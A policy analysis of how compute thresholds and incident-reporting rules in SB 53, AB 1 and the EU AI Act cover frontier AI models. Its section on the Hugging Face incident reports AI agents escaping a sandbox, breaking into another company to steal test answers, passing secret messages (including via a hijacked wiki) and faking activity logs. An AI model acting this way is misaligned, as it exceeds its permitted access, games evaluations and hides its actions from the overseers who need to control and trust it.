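ARI's blueprint has a single tier with demanding duties. Covered developers would have to meet federal minimum standards for their safety frameworks, and government examiners would check the frameworks and whether developers follow them. Developers would also report confidentially every quarter on how far they have automated AI research. Internal use would count as deployment. The regulator would review the compute threshold on a fixed cycle and eventually replace it with a definition based on capabilities. The scheme would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

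ARI's spending test would exclude few developers at first. If an Nvidia H100 chip rents for $2.50 an hour and runs at half its peak speed, a training run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $140 million, which is above ARI's $100 million threshold. If the rental price fell by two-thirds, a company could do one such run a year for about $47 million and stay outside the rules.

### A worked example

Three invented companies show how the results can differ. The size test is Anthropic's, applied on its own. A model meets the capability test if it can break into well-defended computer systems without human help.

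- A startup with $20 million in annual revenue trains a general-purpose model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The model is good at drafting contracts and poor at hacking.
- A large laboratory with $30 billion in annual revenue trains a flagship model with 10^27 FLOP, and it is an expert hacker. The laboratory then distils it into a small model, using 5 × 10^24 FLOP, that keeps most of the hacking skill.
- A company with 12 employees downloads an open model, which anyone can modify. The original developer trained it with 3 × 10^26 FLOP. The company fine-tunes it, meaning that it trains the model a little further, on hacking examples. The result is an expert hacker without safeguards.

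The open model has 1 trillion parameters and the company fine-tunes it on 1 billion tokens. That takes 6 × 10^12 × 10^9 = 6 × 10^21 FLOP, or 0.002% of the original training compute.

| | Compute test | Size test | Capability test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Startup | Covered at 10^25, not at 10^26 | Not covered | Not covered |
| Laboratory's flagship | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Laboratory's small model | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
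| Fine-tuned open model | Depends on whose compute counts | Not covered | Covered |

The laboratory's small model is a good argument for entity-based rules, which cover it because of the company's size, regardless of how little compute was used to train it. The capability test gives the right answer in every row, but the startup has to pay for testing to learn that the rule doesn't apply to it.

Whether the rules cover the fine-tuned model and the small company that modified it depends on how each law is worded. SB 53 (codified text at Counsel Stack) counts both the original training run and later fine-tuning toward a model's total compute, so the modified model is probably a frontier model. But the law defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, the threshold amount of compute to train the model, so the small company most likely isn't one. The FRONTIER Act counts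 compute in a similar way but lacks California's wording about what the developer itself has used, so the company's status is more open to argument. In the EU, the Commission's guidelines generally treat a company that modifies a model as a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute, which here would be 10^26 FLOP.

Most adjustments to open models are harmless, so lawmakers have good reason not to cover everyone who makes one. Only the capability test distinguishes this company from companies that make harmless adjustments, and in practice nobody would run the test, because no regulator knows the company exists. To prevent this case, a regulator would have to regulate the original developer before that developer published the model.

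### The dispute over 10^25 FLOP

When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in 2025, it called 10^26 FLOP an acceptable starting point but warned that this threshold might not cover some powerful models. In June 2026 it proposed lowering the threshold to 10^25 FLOP, based on its current understanding of how much training a potentially dangerous model needs. The proposal also included the size test, so it would not have covered startups.

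A draft federal bill that leaked in October defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^25 FLOP, according to Rijo (2026) in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*. The draft has two tiers and a $500 million revenue test, but a startup could still fall into the lower tier under this definition.

The document doesn't name Anthropic, but *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthony Cimino, the head of the company's federal affairs team, describing the document as a translation of Anthropic's framework into legislative language. The translation did not match the framework on coverage. Amodei has since said that he hadn't read the text and that his team went beyond its intended task, according to *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework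 Into Federal Legislative Text* (EconoTimes, 2026).

David Sacks, a former AI adviser in the Trump administration, criticised the draft on 17 October. In a post excerpted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he accepted that some of the draft's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies but warned that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

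Sacks returned to the subject on 30 November, the day Amodei published a letter urging Congress to act. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that Sacks put the threshold at about one-hundredth of the roughly 10^27 FLOP of leading models. Sacks also argued that large companies can absorb compliance costs more easily than small ones.

Sacks's objection to the draft is reasonable. At $2.50 per chip-hour, a training run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $14 million, which a well-funded startup can afford. If compliance cost $1 million a year, it would take 5% of the revenue of the startup in the example and about 0.003% of the large laboratory's. The objection is much weaker against the June proposal, which exempts any company with no more than $500 million in AI revenue and no more than $1 billion a year in research and development spending.

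But a model far below the frontier may still be dangerous. Sacks compares the threshold with the best models, while Anthropic compares it with the smallest ones that might be dangerous, and both comparisons can be accurate. Testing models between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP for dangerous capabilities would settle much of the disagreement. The higher threshold is good enough for now if those models can't give serious help with an attack. Otherwise, exempting small developers spares them paperwork without reducing the danger.

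A lower threshold doesn't necessarily make a bill stronger. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, considers the leaked draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, even though the Act's compute threshold is ten times higher. Hashim thinks the draft might make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it is today.

The Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, sees no strong technical basis for either number. The 10^26 figure first appeared in a 2023 US executive order, before any model on the market had reached it. xAI's Grok 3 was the first to pass it, in February 2025, and the research group Epoch AI, which the Center cites, projects that more than 200 notable models will be above it by 2030. The think tank wants Congress to direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, to write a definition based on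 dangerous capabilities and update it regularly.

Such a definition would be better targeted, but it would have the drawbacks of any capability test. The Center for Data Innovation also wants the category to stay small. That may be impossible if many models acquire the dangerous capabilities, and regulators would then have to choose between covering only the most advanced models and covering every model that has those capabilities.

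## Did the first frontier AI laws reach the models and incidents of 2026?

California's SB 53 had been in force for about six months when OpenAI's models broke into another company's servers in the summer of 2026. The law probably didn't require OpenAI to report the break-in. In December an Anthropic co-founder said most of the Claude models released that year fell below the law's compute threshold. So the law had gaps in both the incidents and the models it covered, and the two gaps need different fixes.

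### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was testing how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased one, could hack. As Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, researchers had turned off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity and kept the models in a sandbox, an isolated environment without internet access. Agents built on the two models exploited an unknown software flaw to get online. They then broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform, to steal the answers to the test, apparently without being told to.

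*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), an article for the San Francisco news site Mission Local, reports that the agents left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. About 1,200 of them found the message board, and 700 joined the attack.

Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and five days later OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible. Much of the detail comes from an investigation by two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to which OpenAI voluntarily gave access. OpenAI limited them to 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, although it had noticed something irregular in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or the company had responded.

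### Which clause left it out

SB 53 requires a report only if the model counts as a frontier model, which means more than 10^26 FLOP of training compute, and the event counts as a "critical safety incident". Four kinds of event qualify:

- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's parameters, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
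- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it doesn't count.

The statutory text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) lists a model "evading the control of its frontier developer" as one way a catastrophe could happen, which fairly describes what happened. But a risk is catastrophic under the law only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The agents injured nobody, and the financial damage was limited.

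Arnold and Llerena thought in July that the incident might meet parts of the remaining clause, on deception, but probably not all of it. The evaluation was meant to elicit hacking, not deception of OpenAI, so the exception for evaluations arguably didn't apply. They were less sure that the agents had deceived anyone, because public reports didn't yet show whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. The faked logs have since strengthened that part of the case. The increase in catastrophic risk is the hardest part to meet, because a theft of test answers is far removed from mass casualties.

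The California Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, was firmer. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, the office's Jonathan Snow said that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. The office later told Mission Local that SB 53 isn't meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the hearing, still calls the question unclear.

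Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish blames the compute threshold instead. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report on a statement of 4 December, he said that relying on 10^26 FLOP alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. He could be right, but he also acknowledged that Anthropic can't see other developers' training figures. Companies usually keep these secret, so outsiders can't tell whether either OpenAI model was above the threshold.

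The definition of an incident seems the better explanation. State officials pointed to it, and it would have been enough on its own. If California had set the threshold at 10^25 FLOP and changed nothing else, OpenAI could still have argued that nobody was hurt and that no catastrophe had become more likely. The compute threshold may have been a second obstacle, but OpenAI knows how much compute it used, and its reported request for changes to the law concerns other matters. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes a request about the kinds of conduct covered and the stage of development, and mentions no request to lower the compute threshold.

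Arnold and Llerena's main criticism is that SB 53's definition makes a company decide whether a model deceived it, or whether an incident points to a larger danger, before it can tell whether it must report. A government often can't answer those questions until it has the facts that a report would provide. Arnold and Llerena would require reports of events that are unexpected, that reveal advanced abilities in fields such as biology or hacking, or that expose a failure of safety or security. They think the definition can be broad because reporting takes so little work. Even a mandatory report under the state laws needs little more than a date and a short summary.

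### The same incident under EU law

*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026), published in the legal publication Lawfare, concludes that the EU AI Act, by contrast, required OpenAI to report the incident, but may not require companies to report future ones. OpenAI did inform the European AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees general-purpose models.

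Providers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. The EU's code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, gives a company five days to report a cybersecurity breach and fifteen days to report serious harm to people's health or rights, to property or to the environment. A breach can therefore be reportable even if nobody is injured.

A later incident could fall outside these rules in at least two ways, both described in The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The first is that the duty to report begins when a company places a model on the market, and OpenAI said that the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was an internal one it never released. The attack may have been reportable only because it also involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which was not described as unreleased. Kwon and Casper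 read the Act more broadly, as covering most internal deployment, which would help close this gap, but their reading is untested.

The other gap is that it isn't obvious which deadline applies when a model does something nobody intended without causing any particular harm. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI agents took over an abandoned German-language wiki and used it for two months to pass messages to each other, leaving about 18,000 posts. They stole nothing, and nobody has shown any measurable damage. OpenAI did file a report with the Commission, but the Commission wouldn't say when the report arrived.

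Outside researchers discovered the wiki before OpenAI said anything publicly. A duty to report is useful only if the company notices the incident, and a better definition wouldn't help it notice.

### Frontier models below the frontier threshold

McCandlish said that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier of AI capability, used less than 10^26 FLOP in training, and that some used much less. He attributed much of the recent improvement to better algorithms and said that outsiders generally overestimate how much compute Anthropic uses. He did not give the training compute for individual models, so nobody outside the company can tell which ones SB 53 covers.

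Anthropic is probably still covered. A company becomes a frontier developer under SB 53 by training one model above the compute threshold, and "most" suggests that at least one Claude model was trained above it. Anthropic would then have to publish a safety framework like any other large developer. But some duties, such as publishing a transparency report before release and reporting critical incidents, depend on each model's compute. A Claude model trained with 8 × 10^25 FLOP could be among the best in the world, and neither duty would apply to it. Even if that model had broken into Hugging Face and injured someone, the law might not have required a report.

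A company that never crossed 10^26 FLOP wouldn't count as a frontier developer, however capable its models were. The threshold therefore regulates the most efficient developers most lightly, though training efficiency has no connection to safety. Anthropic believes that it trains more efficiently than its competitors, and McCandlish said that a threshold of 10^25 FLOP might therefore affect it more than most other developers. The statement is more credible because Anthropic is arguing for a rule that would cover more of its own models. Anthropic had also kept these figures secret for competitive reasons, and McCandlish conceded that disclosing even this much has a downside.

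The statement also weakens part of David Sacks's case against the lower threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Sacks put leading models at roughly 10^27 FLOP, which would be about a hundred times the threshold, but for most of the year's Claude models the gap is less than tenfold. The statement doesn't affect the objection about compliance costs for startups.

McCandlish doesn't think moving the threshold is enough. He wants regulation to consider what models can do and how much AI is speeding up AI research, because capabilities could keep improving quickly even if training runs stop growing.

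### SB 53 after a year

In November the Carnegie Endowment published *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a review of SB 53's approach. It describes a dilemma about evidence: if lawmakers act too soon, they may lock in rules that don't work, but if they wait, they leave people exposed to serious risks. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence for later laws. The law trusts companies to design and disclose their own safety practices, and it gives public bodies a role in checking what the companies claim.

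The review calls the law a critical first step but finds that California still needs to build up the organisations that can evaluate models, make sure that government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for recursive self-improvement, in which AI fully automates AI research. The review also notes that risks which were hypothetical when the law passed are now documented, including models that exploit unknown software flaws and get into outside databases. Its lead writer, Scott Singer, also worked on the 2025 California report that proposed "trust but verify", so this is a sympathetic assessment.

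The law was supposed to produce evidence about AI risk, and it did that badly in the Hugging Face incident, the year's most important. What the public knows about the incident came from the victim, from OpenAI's voluntary disclosures and from investigators whom OpenAI admitted on its own terms. The state may have learned something from the confidential summaries of internal risk that large developers must file, but if so it hasn't told the public.

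Verification under SB 53 has also been weak. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) warned before the law took effect that it had no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. ARI also quoted Governor Gavin Newsom's verdict that the law "does a little, not enough". At the August hearing, Bauer-Kahan said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

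### AB 1

OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California on 21 August to strengthen it. OpenAI wanted developers to monitor frontier models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and it wanted the law to cover conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. That description closely matches the Hugging Face attack but is a poor match for the German wiki incident, in which nobody took anything confidential.

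Newsom ordered a review in September. The resulting recommendations, summarised in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), went well beyond OpenAI's request. They included safety standards set by the state, independent testing during training as well as deployment, wider incident reporting, a power to order an emergency shutdown, and a power for the state to cap recursive self-improvement.

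Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1 on 7 December, the first day of the new legislative session. The bill would rewrite SB 53 and rename it the ASSURE Act. Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) summarises the bill's main duties, and Mowshowitz's *RTFB* (2026) gives the new compute threshold.

| | SB 53 | AB 1 as introduced |
|---|---|---|
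| Frontier model | Over 10^26 FLOP | Over 10^25 FLOP |
| Large developer | Over $500 million annual revenue | Over $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days, or sooner if there is an imminent risk of death or injury | 24 hours, or one hour if lives are at imminent risk |
| Loss of control without injury | Probably not reportable | Reportable in cases like those of summer 2026 |
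| Internal use | Confidential summaries of risk | Assessment of catastrophic risk before use |
| Outside oversight | None required | Evaluators whom the state assigns to work inside large developers |
| Emergency orders | None | Office of Emergency Services can order a developer to contain an incident or disclose information |

AB 1 addresses both gaps, and both changes are needed. If it adopted only the new definition, whether a developer had to report the next Hugging Face incident would depend on whether the model had passed 10^26 FLOP, and developers don't publish their training compute. Lowering the threshold alone would cover more models, but developers would still not have to report an incident until someone was hurt. The embedded evaluators might also help with incidents that a company misses or is slow to disclose, although they could hardly watch thousands of agents themselves.

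*California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (Washenko, 2026) describes a bill that would extend the rules to more companies and to model development. The invented startup in the earlier comparison of coverage tests, with its harmless model of 2 × 10^25 FLOP, would become a frontier developer. It would have some duties, but it would need embedded evaluators only if it spent more than $100 million a year on frontier research. The invented laboratory's small hacking model, at 5 × 10^24 FLOP, would still be under the threshold. Evaluators inside the laboratory could notice such a model, but the duties specific to frontier models wouldn't apply to it.

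Mowshowitz strongly supports the bill but expects changes to fix technical problems. The state's attorney general is co-sponsoring both the bill and SB 27, a companion bill that would limit the pace of AI research. Timing may be a bigger problem than winning support. Moses (2026) explains in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that California bills normally take effect the January after they pass, and that an urgency clause needs a two-thirds vote. Without one, AB 1 would probably take effect in January 2028, about a year and a half after the attack.

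### Was a narrow law the price of having one?

California's legislature had passed a stronger bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have required developers to assess whether their models could cause mass casualties and to be able to shut those models down. It would also have required annual independent audits from January 2026 and let the attorney general see the unredacted reports. Eight of the state's members of Congress urged Governor Newsom to reject the bill, arguing that the risks were "hypothetical", and he vetoed it that September.

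State senator Scott Wiener then based a new bill, SB 53, on the advice in the California report, which Newsom had commissioned when he vetoed Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047. *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* announced the main amendments in July 2025, and Newsom signed the bill that September. The new law had no audit or shutdown requirement.

Supporters of SB 53 can argue that it was the best law available. Newsom vetoed the stronger bill, SB 1047, while the weaker SB 53 gave New York and Illinois a model and gave AB 1 a law to amend. Newsom's office makes a similar point, that SB 53 was designed to be updated as threats change. Nor is the compromise to blame for everything the law missed, since SB 1047 used the same 10^26 FLOP threshold and would also have had trouble with the Claude models that McCandlish describes.

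Wiener believes that SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face attack because the bill gave the state several ways to get involved. That is plausible, but Wiener wrote the bill and was running for Congress when he said it. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group now co-sponsoring AB 1, makes the more modest claim in Mission Local that California could have begun working out mandatory audits and obligations to prevent loss of control. A former OpenAI employee estimated that the bill would have moved state policy forward by about two years.

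Defending the compromise as necessary to pass the law overlooks that it consisted of separate concessions, which an analysis for the California Legislature lists. Lawmakers cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, and kept risk assessments for internal models out of public view. They also narrowed some categories of critical safety incident to those that result in harm. This last change matters most here because a limit of this kind probably excused OpenAI from reporting.

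In *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, Winshell (2025) attributes the weakening of the bill to lobbying by the technology industry. Companies would understandably fight over audits, which are expensive and give outsiders power. It seems less likely that the bill would have failed if it had required a short confidential notice after a model got out of control, though we can't be sure. A broad reporting duty would have been a small burden on companies, and it was the part of the law best suited to finding out whether the "hypothetical" risks were real.

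Lawmakers also gave up a quicker way to correct the mistake. Earlier drafts let the attorney general revise the law's definitions, according to FPF's *California's SB 53*, but the final law only has the Department of Technology recommend changes to the legislature. New York and Illinois adopted the same definition of a critical safety incident, so AB 1 would fix it only in California. The draft Great American AI Act could block even that fix, since it would override state laws on AI model development for three years, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026).

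## Why does a fixed compute threshold stop tracking risk?

AB 1 would lower California's compute threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP, but the new threshold would also become outdated. As in the invented example of the 10^25 rule, better methods would allow dangerous models to be built with less compute than the threshold, and growing budgets would push ordinary models above it.

Both errors had appeared at the EU's 10^25 threshold by 2025, as four OpenAI models illustrate. The compute figures below come from Epoch AI, which keeps a list of models that probably exceed the threshold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) provides the scores, using results from 38 benchmarks (standard tests of AI ability) to place 179 models on a single scale.

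| Model | Estimated training compute | Above 10^25 FLOP? | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 2.1 × 10^25 | Yes | 1.60 |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10^25 | Yes | 2.09 |
| o1-mini | Probably under 10^25 | Probably not | 2.16 |
| o4-mini | Probably under 10^25 | Probably not | 2.47 |

The best model in this group, o4-mini, was probably under the threshold, and the worst was over it. Ho and colleagues found that the best models gained about 0.55 points a year, so o4-mini was about a year and a half of progress ahead of GPT-4. The comparison somewhat favours the two small models, because these models reason at length before answering and the benchmarks lean towards maths and reasoning. A high score doesn't make a model dangerous. But a regulator who used compute to guess which of these models was most capable would have guessed wrong.

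### How long a threshold lasts

The time it takes for a dangerous ability to slip under a threshold depends on algorithmic efficiency, meaning the fall over time in the compute needed to reach a given capability. Suppose an ability takes C0 FLOP today and efficiency improves by a factor of g each year. If g is 3, a developer needs a third as much compute next year and a ninth the year after. After t years the ability takes C0 / g^t FLOP. Setting this equal to the threshold T and solving for t gives the crossing time:

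t = ln(C0 / T) / ln(g)

Suppose the ability first appears in a model trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, about the size of the training run for xAI's Grok 4, the largest in Epoch AI's public figures. California's threshold is 10^26 FLOP, so C0 / T is 5. At g = 3, the crossing time is 1.61 / 1.10, or about 1.5 years. At g = 10, it is 1.61 / 2.30, or about 0.7 years.

The time gained by lowering the threshold grows only with the logarithm of the cut. A tenfold cut adds ln(10) / ln(g) years, which is 2.1 years at g = 3 and one year at g = 10. AB 1 would make a tenfold cut, but without an urgency clause it would probably take effect about 13 months after its introduction. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, those gains would cancel out the cut before the law took effect.

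The formula probably overestimates C0. The first model to show an ability is unlikely to be the smallest one that could have it, so the true C0 is often lower than that model's compute. If C0 is already below T, as McCandlish's statement suggests it may be for some abilities of recent Claude models, the crossing time is negative and the threshold never covered the ability.

### How fast efficiency is improving

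Estimates of g vary widely. The most widely used figure, about 3, comes from a 2024 paper, also led by Anson Ho, on 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports its result as a halving of the pre-training compute needed for a fixed level of performance every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. At that rate, the compute needed falls by a factor of 2.7 a year, with an interval of 1.8 to 6.3.

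Ho and colleagues' 2025 estimate covers newer models and gives a central figure of 6. They assumed that a model's capability score S depends on its training compute C as follows:

S = k × ln(C) + b

Here k is the amount that extra compute helps, and b captures the quality of the methods and data. The calculation then had three steps:

1. To find k, they compared models of different sizes within the same family of Meta's Llama models. Meta trained each family with one recipe, so differences in score within a family should come from compute alone. The average k across three families was 0.168.
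2. They used this k to work out b for other models, and found that b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable ones.
3. A rise of 0.297 in b gives the same score with less compute, by a factor of e^(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6.

The main weakness is the uncertainty in k. The Llama 2 family alone gives a factor of 4 a year, Llama 3.1 gives 20, and the full range is 1 to 50. When Ho and colleagues looked at the models with the best methods for their time instead of the most capable ones, the central estimate rose to 9.

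MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) takes a more direct approach. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a non-profit that favors halting frontier AI development.) For each level of capability, the paper fits a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached it with less compute than any before them. The compute needed falls 16-fold a year by the median slope and 60-fold by a weighted average. This is arguably the measurement a regulator wants, since it tracks the least compute needed to reach an ability that someone has already demonstrated. It is also very noisy, because each line passes through only a few models. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolated, that would be a fivefold gain every month, or 244 million-fold a year.

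Anson Ho reviewed these studies in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* in February 2026. The error bars on the published estimates ran from 1.1 to 300 times a year. Ho's best guess was 10 times a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2 and 50, though he said this guess might change from day to day.

| Yearly efficiency gain (g) | Basis | Time to fall from 5 × 10^26 to 10^26 | Time to fall to 10^25 |
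|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Low end of Epoch AI's interval | 2.3 years | 5.6 years |
| 3 | The 2024 paper | 1.5 years | 3.6 years |
| 6 | Ho and colleagues | 0.9 years | 2.2 years |
| 10 | Epoch AI's best guess | 0.7 years | 1.7 years |
| 16 | MIRI's median | 0.6 years | 1.4 years |
| 50 | High end of Epoch AI's interval | 0.4 years | 1.0 years |

Papers from autumn 2026 haven't narrowed the range much. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) cites estimates of 3 for pre-training and 3.5 for the whole training process, and warns that compute figures for models since 2024 are uncertain. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites a rate of 3.22, with a 90% interval of 1.54 to 6.75. That rate is based on the falling price of running open models, after adjusting for cheaper hardware, and training may not have become cheaper at the same rate.

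The true rate is plausibly lower than Ho's estimate of 10. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for an estimated 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. They took a small modern language model, removed its improvements one at a time, and measured how much more compute it then needed. These improvements explained less than a tenfold gain. Most of the rest seemed to come from the switch to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, and from a better balance between model size and training data. Both changes help more as models get larger.

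This matters for thresholds because part of the measured gain may have come from using the same methods at a larger scale, which improves the best models but doesn't reduce the compute needed next year to match an ability that exists today. The evidence is thin, though, because Gundlach and colleagues ran their experiments at or below about 10^18 FLOP and extrapolated to models 100,000 times larger.

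On the other hand, Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their data because they wanted to isolate better algorithms. A regulator has no reason to leave them out, because an expert hacking model built with 10^24 FLOP would be just as dangerous whether its developer used less compute by improving the algorithm or by copying a larger model. Ho also notes that the published estimates don't fully capture gains from post-training, which have been large.

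These estimates all rest on general benchmarks, and the rates for hacking or biology could differ a lot. For now, a regulator who sets a threshold at a fifth of the compute needed for a dangerous ability can probably expect it to work for between five months and a little over two years.

### More models above the line

The number of models above each threshold has been growing quickly. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, counted 23 models above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2024. Epoch AI's list has 33, plus another 22 that it can't confidently rule out, and it runs only to mid-2025. Forecasts for the next few years are much higher:

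| Threshold | Date | Central forecast | Range | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | End of 2028 | 165 | 103 to 306 | Kumar and Manning |
| 10^26 FLOP | Start of 2027 | About 30 | 10 to 80 | Epoch AI |
| 10^26 FLOP | End of 2028 | 81 | Up to 148 | Kumar and Manning |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2030 | 235 | 61 to 528 | Epoch AI |

The Epoch AI forecasts come from *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) and cover only notable models, such as those that are highly cited or widely used. They count each large training run once, however many variants the developer makes from it. They also assume the largest runs keep growing 4.6-fold a year. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts recent growth at 5-fold, so that assumption has held up. The forecast for 2027 could still be too high if many leading developers now train their models below 10^26 FLOP, as Anthropic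 mostly did this year.

A fixed threshold can cover more models over time without becoming over-inclusive. Because methods improve, a model trained with 10^26 FLOP in 2029 will be more capable than one trained with the same compute today. If today's model can already help build a weapon, a rule that covers 200 such models in 2030 covers the right ones.

The number of models above the threshold is a bigger problem for a rule aimed at the frontier. The EU Act ties systemic risk to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The drafters of the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow it, according to a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*. They thought a threshold of 10^25 FLOP may have been appropriate when it covered a handful of models, but doubted it would remain so. If the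 largest training run uses 5 × 10^26 FLOP and that figure grows 5-fold a year, the largest run in two years will use 1.25 × 10^28 FLOP. A model just above the EU threshold will then have used less than 0.1% as much compute.

Some models exceed the threshold because of the compute used to train them to generate video. Epoch AI's list includes OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo 2 and Veo 3. These models can do harm, for example through deepfakes, but they are unlikely to help anyone break into a hospital's network.

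### Computation at the time of use

Extra computation during inference, when someone uses a trained model, can make the model more capable without adding to its training compute, as it did with o1. The model might reason for longer, attempt a problem many times and keep the best answer, or work through a task in steps with software tools.

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, September 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a model that answers immediately needs 10^26 FLOP of training to gain an ability, while a model that does enough extra computation per question needs only 10^24. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate that developers can cut the compute needed to run a model by a factor of ten if they use 10 to 100 times more compute to train it. If the trade works about as well in reverse, the model trained with 10^24 FLOP would need 10 to 100 times more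 computation per answer than the other model.

That would be ruinous for a free chatbot with a billion users. It matters much less to a criminal group that needs one working attack, and the price is falling. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year.

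Ansari compared three sets of rules: the EU Act, the US executive order of 2023 (since revoked) and the UK's emerging voluntary code. All three use training compute to decide what is covered, and none attaches an obligation to inference. The sample is small and only the EU Act is binding law, but newer state laws in the US also use training compute this way. A provider covered by the EU Act still has duties while people use its model, but no amount of inference compute can bring a model under these rules if its training run was too small.

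Ansari then assessed 20 ways to govern inference, in three groups: monitoring how people use models, verifying facts such as which model is running, and enforcing limits. For 15 of them, at least one major company already has the underlying technology in commercial use. But Ansari rated none of the 20 as adequate against a government with advanced capabilities that runs the model itself, and found that fine-tuning can remove controls built into a model. The ratings are mostly one person's judgement. A second rater checked seven of them and agreed exactly on five.

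### Distillation

Distilling a large model into a small one can cut training compute in one step. Epoch AI cites the early example of DistilBERT, a small copy of Google's language model BERT that kept 97% of the original's capabilities with about 3% of the training compute. At g = 3, ordinary progress would take more than three years to cut compute that much.

The compute saving is partly an accounting effect, because most efficiency studies, like the Commission's guidelines, don't count the compute used to train the larger model. Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* suggests that OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet were probably distilled from larger models.

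Someone has to train a large model before anyone can distill it, and distillation doesn't add abilities the large model lacks. A regulator that oversees the large model's developer can therefore learn of a new ability before it spreads to smaller models, but this doesn't help once an outsider trains a model on the large one's outputs.

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he warned that smaller, specialised models could be as dangerous as the large ones the bill covered, or more so. *Beyond FLOPs* (Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, 2026), by two lawyers at the firm Cravath, cites this warning and adds that some developers may keep their models under a threshold to avoid regulation.

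### Progress without larger pre-training runs

Early frontier AI rules relied on pre-training being the main source of new capabilities. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) explains that regulators could identify the few companies able to do large training runs, because those runs need scarce chips and a lot of power. Regulators could also roughly predict how well larger models would perform, because researchers had found scaling laws, which are regular relationships between the size of a run and the performance of the resulting model.

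Caputo warned in January 2025 that this period might be ending. Companies were reportedly disappointed with their latest large training runs, and the supply of text was limited, with one estimate putting the world's stock at about 300 trillion tokens when leading models already used around 15 trillion. If pre-training reached a limit, more companies could reach it too, and they would then look for an advantage elsewhere, such as in reasoning. The laws would become less effective just as the number of companies and methods grew.

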